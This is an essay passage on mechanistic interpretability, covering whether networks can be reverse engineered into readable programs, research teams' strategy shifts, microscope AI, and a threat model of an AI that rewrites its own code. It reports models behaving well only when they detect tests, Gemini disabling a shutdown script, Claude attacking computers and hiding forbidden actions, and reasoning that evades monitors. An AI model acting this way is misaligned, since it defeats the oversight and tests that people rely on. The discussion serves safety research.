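| Description of a neuron | That neuron's strong activations | Everything else |
| Neuron circuit for verbs | Nothing | The weights of the neurons in the circuit |

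Testing one description at a time also hides how errors build up. If each layer's description preserved 99% of what the next layer needed and these losses compounded, 38% would be left after 96 layers. Real errors may partly cancel or grow faster. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in their corrected version of the 18-layer model and made the same changes in the model itself. The effects in the two were fairly similar one layer later but diverged much more over the following layers. Networks trained to have very few connections reduce this problem, but they are much weaker than ordinary models that use the same amount of compute.

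There are also far more functions than variables. At five seconds each, a person could read labels for all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in about 80 eight-hour days. But those neurons form about 100 billion pairs in different layers, and any pair could be connected through the residual stream. At the same pace, reading a line about each pair would take 48,000 years. Most of these connections are probably too weak to matter, but someone has to find out which ones, and many weak connections can matter together.

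An attribution graph avoids this problem by showing only the connections that mattered for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues want connections that hold for every prompt, as a program's functions do, but found most of them hard to understand. Some are accidents of overlapping features, and others depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to. Features can also be too specific to serve as variables. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for all of them.

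They had more success with the addition of small numbers. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5. This is a readable function that applies to many prompts, and the researchers could check each feature on every sum. The check showed that they had mislabelled several features when they relied only on examples from ordinary text. They had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 16 + 29, but only the mistaken one fits 12 + 13. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common for features connected with refusing a request, where nobody can list all the cases.

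## Why research teams pursue or abandon the full goal

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim in 2025, and Anthropic's team moved away from it over the following year. Both had access to large models and far more computing power than most others who have tried. Their judgement is some evidence, because people who spend years on a problem also learn from unpublished failed experiments.

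A team's decision to pursue or abandon the full goal can be weak evidence of whether the goal is feasible, because the team also weighs other factors, such as timing and potential benefits. A team that sees an 80% chance of success within 20 years but expects dangerous AI systems within five should probably work on something else. Leo Gao wants the work to continue, though he acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding may be impossible. He argues that the potential benefits justify the attempt.

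### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's move away from full reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was first author of the study that explained how a network performs modular addition. Earlier that year, the podcast host Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

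Under the new approach, researchers start from a problem that someone must solve for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to turn out well. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the problem on a current model, and try the simplest methods first.

The team's leading example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested how often the model acted against its developers' intentions and got a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Researchers at Anthropic partly corrected for this as follows:

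1. They ran the model on a pair of prompts, one about being in a test and the other about talking to a real user.
2. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, which gave a direction standing for "this is a test".
3. They repeated the original tests while subtracting this direction from the model's activations. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda stressed that years of work on near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to this result. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the problem it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely. Either way, the example shows that researchers can do useful safety work with a very incomplete understanding, but not that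 a complete one is out of reach.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders bears more closely on feasibility. It spent the first half of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It then tried using them, predicting that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one. This prediction was mostly wrong. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether the model has information about a person. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler methods usually worked better.

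These results lowered the team's opinion of one tool. Its reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse engineering is still far off are more general:

- Autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the error isn't just noise.
- Self-repair makes the results of ablation hard to interpret.
- Networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best models.
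- Models increasingly work through long chains of their own text and use outside tools, which makes the algorithm to explain much more complicated.

The team thinks a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Past successes came from the legible part. If this is right, many lines of a complete description would contain numbers that nobody could explain.

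Even so, the team says that the full goal might be achievable with more time and investment, and that its strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to work. On whether it is giving up, the team answers, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes".

Another of its examples involved no work on a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found that Gemini was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

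### Anthropic's update

Anthropic has moved towards research that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. One of the main reasons Lindsey gives, in the update of 3 December 2026, is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their thinking, which makes their written reasoning less useful to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

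Recent incidents are another reason not to wait for a complete description of a network. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and which details of the situation influenced it. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how training will change a model's behaviour. These needs are urgent, and would be even if a complete description were certain to arrive in 2040.

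One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to produce, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. This judgment deserves some weight because it comes from a team whose main aim had been the complete account. But the difficulty so far doesn't show that the full goal is impossible, and a team that expected it to take decades would have made the same choice.

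The translations come from tools such as the natural language autoencoders described earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the tool than without it. Anthropic now runs monitors based on similar tools in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

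The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction. It no longer expects to understand this mainly by splitting a network into parts and describing every interaction.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's decisions are not independent. Google DeepMind's leading example was work that Lindsey's team did on Sonnet 4.5, and Lindsey gave feedback on a draft of Google DeepMind's post. The two groups could therefore be making the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be.

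### Gao's case for continuing

Gao's essay appeared four days after Google DeepMind's. Gao worked on interpretability at OpenAI and presented the essay as a personal view.

The first argument is a comparison of two ways to find a bug. A programmer can print one variable at a time, rerunning the program for each, or use a debugger, which pauses the program and shows all its variables. In Gao's experience, people who switch to a debugger suddenly notice wrong assumptions they didn't know they had made.

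The investigation of Gemini resembles the first way. The researchers made a guess, changed the prompt and ran the model again. This worked because Gemini's output showed the source of its confusion. A scheming model, one that hides its real aims, might behave exactly like an honest one in every such test. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would be most valuable in that case.

Researchers can already pause a network and look at every activation, much as a debugger lets them inspect a program's variables. But a debugger is so helpful because programmers have named the variables, and a network's activations have no names. Gao's argument shows why such names would be useful, but not that anyone can supply them.

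Gao's second argument is about future models, which may be very different from today's. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Similarly, developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell which changes to a model would stop the method from working. Gao says that many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

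A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that pragmatic methods may undermine themselves. If developers use a detector of bad thoughts to decide how to train a model, they favour models whose bad thoughts the detector misses. The commenter hopes a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause of a problem.

Gao also thinks the field is making measurable progress. GPT-2's circuit for names consisted of whole attention heads, with 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models that Gao's team trained, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team built the sparse models to be readable, but guesses the methods can be extended to existing models.

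The next goal would be an interpretable GPT-1, named after the language model OpenAI released in 2018. Studying it would show which patterns recur inside models, and researchers could use those patterns to make an interpretable GPT-2 more cheaply. On this plan, a method too expensive for the best models could still be an essential step. But if researchers reach the goal by training a new sparse model, they will have a readable model about as good as GPT-1 without having decompiled GPT-1 itself.

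### AI agents as the workforce

People have done much of the field's work by hand. Cammarata hopes AI agents will change this by running very large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. If most neurons are readable as they are, agents can study the network directly and test each explanation immediately.

Part of Cammarata's optimism comes from the retrained InceptionV1, which stayed broadly legible across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts. Cammarata calls the retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood.

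AI agents already do part of the reverse-engineering, such as writing descriptions of neurons, and Google DeepMind counts investigations by agents among the field's successes. Automation helps most where software can check the results, and less with deciding what would count as a complete explanation.

According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks suggest that OpenAI sees value in the research, though it may want it for purposes well short of a complete description. Goodfire has a financial stake in the optimistic view.

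### The debate between Segerie and Bushnaq

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Lucius Bushnaq debated many of the same questions in September 2023. Segerie had just published an essay criticising almost every argument that interpretability would help with safety. Bushnaq was an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research and later co-wrote the study that split a four-layer model's weights into parts.

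Neither speaker in the transcript *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* was impressed by the field's results. Segerie called the work on GPT-2's circuit for names excellent, but pointed out that the circuit's description was already huge and incomplete, even though it covered only how the model chose between two names, not how it predicted that a name should come next. Bushnaq thought almost nobody had truly reverse-engineered anything, with modular addition the one likely exception.

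Segerie took the messy circuit as a sign that language is too fuzzy to describe exactly, but Bushnaq blamed the choice of parts into which the network was divided. Someone with a record of every transistor in a laptop's processor could not find the web browser by asking which transistors belong to it. They would first have to translate the record into machine instructions, and could then separate the browser from the other programs. Bushnaq expected a similar translation to exist for networks.

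Bushnaq, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi later, argued from the fact that networks perform well on new data. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients fitted to internet text would amount to a lookup table and fail on any text outside that data. GPT-3 has as many parameters but does well on new text, so Bushnaq inferred that it runs a much simpler algorithm than its size suggests.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers an explanation. Many settings of a network's parameters give the same function, unlike a polynomial's coefficients, where each setting gives a different one. In the two-neuron network, for example, rescaling either neuron's parameters can leave the output unchanged. Each neuron therefore has one redundant parameter, so the nine parameters count as at most seven. Bushnaq argued that training finds solutions where this reduction is very large.

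Segerie called this one of the best arguments for feasibility that he had heard, but replied that a short description need not be one that people can understand. A commenter added that even if a trillion parameters had the complexity of 100 million, that would still be far too many for a person to comprehend. Segerie also suggested that some skills, such as playing chess endgames, might consist of memorised cases with no short description. Bushnaq responded by proposing to treat these cases as a database and concentrate on the algorithm that determines when to consult it.

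They also disagreed about whether reverse engineering is the easiest way to get a readable program. Segerie said that an engineer who finds a bug in unfamiliar code often does better to rewrite that part than to patch it, and that language models could help people write explicit code that does what GPT-4 does. Bushnaq replied that people had tried for decades to write a program that could talk, and that an AI system clever enough to succeed might be too dangerous to rely on. GPT-6 Astra's later results suggest that success depends heavily on the task. It wrote an excellent program for Breakout but did poorly at writing a network to read handwritten digits.

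Bushnaq did not expect good interpretability to be especially difficult or slow to achieve. Three years later, the decomposition of the four-layer model was still far from faithful. This is stronger evidence against that forecast than against the argument that a simpler description exists.

### Facts and priorities

The two sides agree on more facts than their conclusions suggest. Gao and Nanda both broadly accepted Bushnaq's 2024 estimate of how badly autoencoders damage a model's predictions. Nanda guessed that autoencoders could still be useful, while Gao wanted better measures of how well they explain a model.

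Google DeepMind and Cammarata disagree about how much of a network is messy. Google DeepMind expects a long tail of obscure rules, while Cammarata thinks nearly all neurons are readable. They could both be right, because a neuron can have a clear meaning even if thousands of weak and obscure influences determine when it fires. To find out, researchers would need to replace both the neurons and the influences on them with written explanations, then measure how much worse the network performs.

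Another factual question is whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones, as Gao's plan requires. Google DeepMind is wary of studying models as small as GPT-2, because researchers can easily end up explaining quirks that larger models don't share. If patterns from an interpretable GPT-1 made GPT-2 much quicker to explain, that would be good evidence for Gao. Cammarata's classifiers already provide some support, but only for images.

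Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long to wait for results. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. It recommends that researchers pause after about two weeks to check whether an exploratory project is making progress. One of Gao's supporters would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. Google DeepMind and this supporter could agree on the prospects of the same unfinished work and still make different decisions about it.

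They also differ over how to judge work in progress. Google DeepMind would judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that methods which look inside a model take more resources than the methods they compete with, so research survives only if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

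Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it thinks too many researchers already prefer undirected work because they enjoy it. It wants full reverse engineering to remain one of several bets, and the sceptical commenter on Gao's essay also wants most research on full reverse engineering to continue. For them, at least, the practical dispute is about how many people should work on it.

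## Why the readable program would be as capable as the network

Suppose Gao and Cammarata turn out to be right, and researchers finish a readable program for a network that outperforms people at some task. The program would then outperform people too. The argument has three steps:

1. A network's ability at a task depends on which outputs it gives for the task's inputs.
2. A faithful program gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
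3. The program therefore does the task as well as the network, even if the network does it better than any person.

A program that gives the same next-token scores as a language model can write the same essays and code and, with the same tools, take the same actions.

The Breakout program that Claude Opus 5.5 extracted should play as well as the network it came from, and it is easier to inspect and edit. A reader can see that the program ignores the bricks and could add a rule for aiming at them, which would be much harder to do by changing the network's weights. Any person or AI system that can read such a program may also be able to improve it.

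The program might still run far more slowly than the network, because chips multiply large tables of numbers very efficiently but handle long chains of `if` statements badly. That would matter in a fast video game, or to anyone paying for the computation. But whoever has the program will usually have the network as well, so they can run the network and read the program.

Networks trained to be readable tend to be weaker than ordinary ones, as Gao and colleagues found with sparse transformers, because the constraint limits what training can produce. Translating a finished network doesn't impose that limit, so the weakness of sparse models doesn't show that a translated program would be weak.

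### What an approximate program would lose

In practice the program would only approximate the network, so its abilities would differ somewhat. Tasks that need many correct steps in a row would probably be among the first affected. Suppose the network makes a mistake that ruins its answer in one step out of 1,000, and the program does so in two. On a test with one-step answers, they score 99.9% and 99.8%. On a task of 1,000 steps, the network succeeds 37% of the time and the program only 14%. The attention programs that Hayes and colleagues tested lowered multiple-choice scores only slightly, but tests with such short answers would not reveal errors that build up over many steps.

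The program may also lack rare skills, because its average loss can be low even if it makes large errors on a few tokens. If those tokens are all chess moves, the program cannot play chess despite its low average loss. For the same reason, a program with the same average loss as the network had partway through training may not have the abilities the network had at that point.

Abilities that exceed people's may be especially hard to keep in a readable program. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. Someone who translated the familiar concepts first might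 get a program that plays like a decent club player, with most of the translation still to do. The study tested only particular human concepts, though, and people might still be able to learn whatever replaces them in the deeper layers.

An approximation occasionally outperforms the original, as the formula for modular addition did. Researchers would have to test a program directly on the tasks to find out which of the network's abilities it has kept.

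### A chess engine that anyone can read

It may seem odd that people could understand every line of a program and still be unable to match it. Chess players have lived with such programs for decades. The core of a simple engine fits in a few lines:

```
VALUE = {"pawn": 1, "knight": 3, "bishop": 3, "rook": 5, "queen": 9, "king": 1000}

def evaluate(board):              # from the point of view of the player to move
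    return sum(VALUE[p] for p in board.mine) - sum(VALUE[p] for p in board.theirs)

def score(board, depth):          # the game ends when someone takes a king
    if depth == 0 or board.game_over: return evaluate(board)
    return max(-score(board.after(move), depth - 1) for move in board.moves)
```

The engine tries every move, every reply and so on down to a fixed depth, counts the pieces at the end of each line of play, and assumes both players choose what is best for them. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

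A typical chess position has about 30 possible moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means scoring around 30⁶, or 730 million, positions. A person who spent five seconds on each position and worked eight hours a day would need almost 350 years to choose one move. A computer that scores ten million positions a second needs 73 seconds, and real engines are faster because they skip lines that cannot affect the result.

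Stronger chess engines have longer evaluation rules and look further ahead. According to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), early engines used human chess knowledge, and their superhuman strength came from computing capacity. The programmers who wrote such an engine could explain all of it and still lose to it.

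Three things that a reader might hope to gain come apart here:

- **Understanding each line.** A programmer can understand this engine in a few minutes. The understanding is useful, because it exposes a bug. In stalemate, a player who is not in check has no legal move, and the game is a draw. This engine lets the player move anyway and lose the king, so it scores stalemate as a win for the other side and may throw away a won game.
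- **Predicting the output.** If the opponent has left a queen undefended, a reader can guess that the engine will take it. In most positions the reader has to run the program.
- **Performing the task unaided.** Reading the code does not help anyone search 730 million positions in their head.

A person can also predict a network's answers and do its task without understanding how the network works. Anyone who can divide by 113 can do both for the modular addition network without having heard of the circles it uses.

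A readable program for a strong language model would probably be like the chess engine in this respect. Its users could check how it chooses a capital city and correct the table it uses, but they could not carry out millions of such lines by hand for every word of an answer.

### Microscope AI

The engine's strength comes from computation, which a reader cannot absorb. Schut and colleagues list two other possible sources of superhuman ability: new ways of reasoning about what people already know, and knowledge that people lack. A reader might be able to learn from either. Microscope AI is a proposal to learn from models in this way.

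Hubinger (2019) described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Developers would train a model to predict data, inspect its internals to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. The model itself would take no actions in the world. Olah's example was Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations, but using it as a microscope would give them access to the knowledge of languages it had to acquire in order to translate.

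In its strict form, the proposal is that people could use the model's knowledge without running the model. How far this works depends on the use. Suppose the readable version of a translation model contains 200,000 rules about Finnish. Linguists could study the rules, and learners could memorise some of them. But to translate as well as the model, someone would have to apply all the rules at once. In practice, that means running them on a computer, which would be running the model again in another form.

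Microscope AI therefore offers only the knowledge people can remember or put into a small, single-purpose program, not the model's full ability. This fits with Olah's view, as Hubinger reports it, that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, AI systems that act for themselves. Olah hadn't entirely given up on microscopes, partly because a group of developers with a large lead might be able to tolerate the disadvantage for quite some time.

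Another difficulty is that networks may become harder to understand once they surpass people. Olah expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because weak networks can't represent concepts cleanly. InceptionV1, for example, is easier to read than the older AlexNet. But Olah guessed that this trend would stop at around human level, after which concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. People most want to learn things from a network that they don't already know, and much of that knowledge may lie beyond that point.

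### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn such concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that people did not have:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move.
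2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored the preferred line higher at every move, using as few activations as possible.
3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.
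4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not represent them consistently better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates were left.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (2, 1) and then (1, 5) along a worse one. The direction (1, 0) reads only the first activation. It gives 3 and then 4 for the preferred line, and 2 and then 1 for the worse one, so it qualifies.

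The method produced directions and example positions, but no written descriptions. The researchers turned the positions into puzzles for four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each player tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
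|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last figure may contain a misprint. The published paper gives that player's gain as 6 percentage points, and the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives a final score of 44%. Both numbers fit a score of 7 out of 16 better. Whether or not it does, the four players' combined score rose from 25% to just under 50%.

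In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight (9 points for 6 by the usual piece values) and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before and two of four afterwards.

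These results suggest that people at the top of a field can learn something from a superhuman model, but the evidence is thin. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had made no difference, there would still have been about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten scores that changed would improve. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although top players do this anyway.

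A second group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers describe no such group, though they did make this comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which improved much more when they trained on examples of a concept than on random positions.

The experiment also differed somewhat from microscope AI, because the grandmasters learned from moves that AlphaZero had chosen while running, and its internals determined only which positions they saw. Even after studying, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in more than half the puzzles, so they had not learned to play like it.

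### Scientific findings from inside models

A clearer example of knowledge that people can use without the model comes from medicine. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on DNA data. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood.

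Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and found that nine features, all tracking fragment length, accounted for most of the model's success at this task. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

The team then built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, which runs without Pleiades. On 25 people from a separate study, it scored 0.78, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen patient as more likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen healthy person 78% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Similar classifiers based on two kinds of measurement that earlier researchers had proposed scored 0.55 and 0.54.

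With so few people, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.95, and the ranges for the three classifiers overlap. Goodfire points out that fragment length might reflect how laboratories collected the samples rather than the disease. For now, the result is better described as a promising hypothesis than, as on the company's *Life Sciences* page, the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

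*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that scGPT, a model trained on single-cell data, contains a structure that reflects how blood cells develop. The researchers turned this structure into a compact, reusable algorithm, which they believe is the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model in this way. Biologists already knew a good deal about how blood cells develop, so the main novelty is the algorithm.

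Each of these projects needed only a small part of a model. Schut and colleagues searched two of AlphaZero's layers, Goodfire relied on nine features in one layer, and the scGPT study concerned a single biological process. Researchers can therefore extract useful knowledge from a model long before they have a complete description of it. This helps the case for microscope AI but weakens one reason for completing the readable program.

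Other attempts have found less. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews their mixed results. Autoencoders trained on protein models recovered concepts that biologists already had, such as binding sites. Researchers looked for the causes of gene activity in single-cell models, including scGPT, but mostly found which genes tend to be active together. Another team trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the orbits accurately, but the team found no sign that the models had learned Newton's laws.

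A complete description of such an orbit model would predict the motion of planets as well as the model does, but readers would not find the law of gravity in it. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, and that developers should train models to represent reusable mechanisms from the start.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating any mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world and testing it without the model where possible. For the Alzheimer's result, that means measuring DNA fragments in many more people. Goodfire says work on larger groups is under way.

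## Arguments that a readable program would be dangerous

A readable program would be easier to correct than the network it came from. For the same reason, it would be easier to make more capable and to use for harm. Some writers on AI safety have therefore argued that successful reverse engineering could make the world more dangerous, and have proposed limits on the research.

### An AI system that rewrites itself

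The most drastic version of the argument appears in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a post from May 2023. Its author took down an earlier draft after a reader warned that it might give someone the idea, then published a longer one when OpenAI announced that it was using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. The author fears the following sequence:

1. Developers build an AI system that outperforms people in most fields. They use training to align it, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intend.
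2. The system becomes good enough at interpretability to write down the algorithms that its own network runs.
3. It replaces some or all of the network with code.
4. It improves the code by reasoning about it, without an expensive training run.
5. Each improvement helps it find the next, so its abilities grow very quickly.
6. Its new abilities give it options that its alignment training never covered, and some of those options are fatal to people.

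Editing code would avoid the enormous training runs that better models need, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that AI could improve suddenly. Suppose a training run takes three months, an edit takes an hour, and each makes the system 1% better. A year of training runs would improve the system by about 4%, while 1,000 edits, which take six weeks, would improve it about 21,000-fold. Improvements would surely become harder to find long before that, but the time per round would still strongly affect how fast the system improves.

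The author lists eight assumptions:

- Networks can become algorithms.
- Those algorithms run efficiently enough on available hardware.
- Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.
- Far higher intelligence is possible than deep learning alone can reach.
- Improvements to the algorithms can feed on themselves.
- Abilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does.
- Interpreting one system completely may teach people little about how to align it.
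- Powerful systems will be widespread before anyone has solved interpretability or alignment.

The author writes the assumption that improvements feed on themselves as "k>1", where k is presumably the ratio of each improvement to the one that made it possible. If k is 0.5, the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement, but if k is 1.5, ten rounds add up to about 113 times the first. Nobody has measured k for a system that edits its own code, and it would probably change as the easy improvements ran out.

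### Whether networks become better as code

The author's main evidence that networks convert to algorithms is the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues explained. The network performs more than 200,000 multiplications to add two numbers. The trigonometric program that describes it needs about 1,700, and a programmer who realises what the program is for can replace all of them with `(a + b) % 113`. Translating the network into a program reduced the computation, but the larger proportional reduction came from recognising the task and already knowing a better method.

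The author also argues that any network can be written as a mathematical function, because it consists of multiplications, sums and a few simple rules. This is true, but the function would contain every weight, so it wouldn't help a reader understand the network. There is still only partial evidence that large language models can be translated into a readable form.

The author's argument allows most of the network to stay as it is, however, provided the system can rewrite the parts responsible for general reasoning. A commenter who knew of no way to turn networks into algorithms agreed that some parts might convert. Another commenter doubted that a network could understand itself, because representing everything in it would take a larger network. This objection seems weaker, since the system could study one circuit at a time and save its notes in a file, though the circuits would have to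 be separate enough to study that way.

The author calls the assumption about hardware perhaps the shakiest, because chips are already very good at multiplying matrices. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second with its special circuits for matrix multiplication, but only 40 trillion at the same precision without them. Code that could not use those circuits would have to use about an eighth as many operations to match the network's speed, and code with many branches would have to use even fewer. The addition program easily meets this requirement, but nobody knows whether a program for a language model would.

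Even a slow program could help a system improve itself, because the system could read the program, find a fault and correct the network. The more important assumption is therefore that code is easier to improve than a network.

In the most substantial reply in the comments, someone who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades argued that little of cognition gains from being made explicit. The commenter accepted that networks do arithmetic wastefully but considered arithmetic a special case, because people already understand it completely. Planning is more typical. The search itself, which tries one option after another, fits in a few lines of code, but its power comes from good guesses about which options are worth considering. The commenter doubted that any short algorithm could make those guesses more efficiently than a network.

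How much a system gains overall depends on how much of its work rewriting can improve. If it rewrites a tenth of its computation so well that this part takes no time, the whole runs only 11% faster, whereas doing the same for nine tenths makes it ten times faster. Language models also already have access to much of the code that would replace their worst parts. For example, a model that can run Python doesn't need a better adder in its weights.

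The commenter added that networks can keep learning from new data while a finished algorithm cannot, so rewriting a network might make it faster but worse at adapting. The author replied that training can produce an efficient algorithm in a network only through small steps that each improve on the last. Evolution never produced steel bones because there was no useful halfway stage, but an engineer can use steel. Similarly, there may be algorithms far better than anything training finds.

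That is possible, and programmers' decades of failure to write a talking program by hand don't disprove it, because they had no working model to study. But if the system has to invent a better algorithm, a description of its present one is only a starting point. GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen also improved the model's test score by changing its weights directly, without retraining or a readable program. A system might therefore begin to modify itself long before anyone could write out its code.

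### Whether alignment would survive

Even if the system improves rapidly, disaster follows only if its goals are wrong or become wrong. The same commenter argued that a well-aligned system would try to preserve its goals and judge each proposed edit by them. A badly aligned system might escape human control without rewriting itself. Self-rewriting would then be one more way for a system to become more capable, and a minor concern compared with alignment.

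The author's own reasoning gives this reply some support. The author says one attraction of editing code is that an AI system need not train a successor whose goals might differ from its own. If a system can protect its goals while changing everything else, a well-aligned one can do so too.

A system that tries to keep its goals when it rewrites itself may still fail. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of changing a goal unnoticed, the goals survive 100 rewrites only 37% of the time. Programmers can prove that code adds correctly because they can define addition exactly, but nobody can yet define a good goal that precisely, so there is no equally clear standard for checking the new code.

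Another commenter asked whether a readable program would at least reveal bad goals, since even GPT-4 could tell whether a written goal was desirable. The author doesn't expect a goal to appear as a line in the program. For example, the Breakout program that language models extracted moves the paddle to where the ball will land, but no line in it mentions points or winning. A reader can infer the aim from five lines but might not from a billion, especially if the goal showed only in how thousands of rules worked together.

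Inspectors could still learn far more from readable code than from weights, so the author's argument depends on the system changing faster than people can inspect it. A commenter on the same post thought that automated interpretability would reduce the danger as long as it kept people able to check the system, and would become dangerous when they stopped checking. The author replied that people might be too slow to help even if they were watching.

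### The ordinary route to self-improvement

AI systems can also speed up AI development without looking inside a network. Like human researchers, they write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train models. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more of the research that produces still more capable AI. A loop that needs no people is often called recursive self-improvement.

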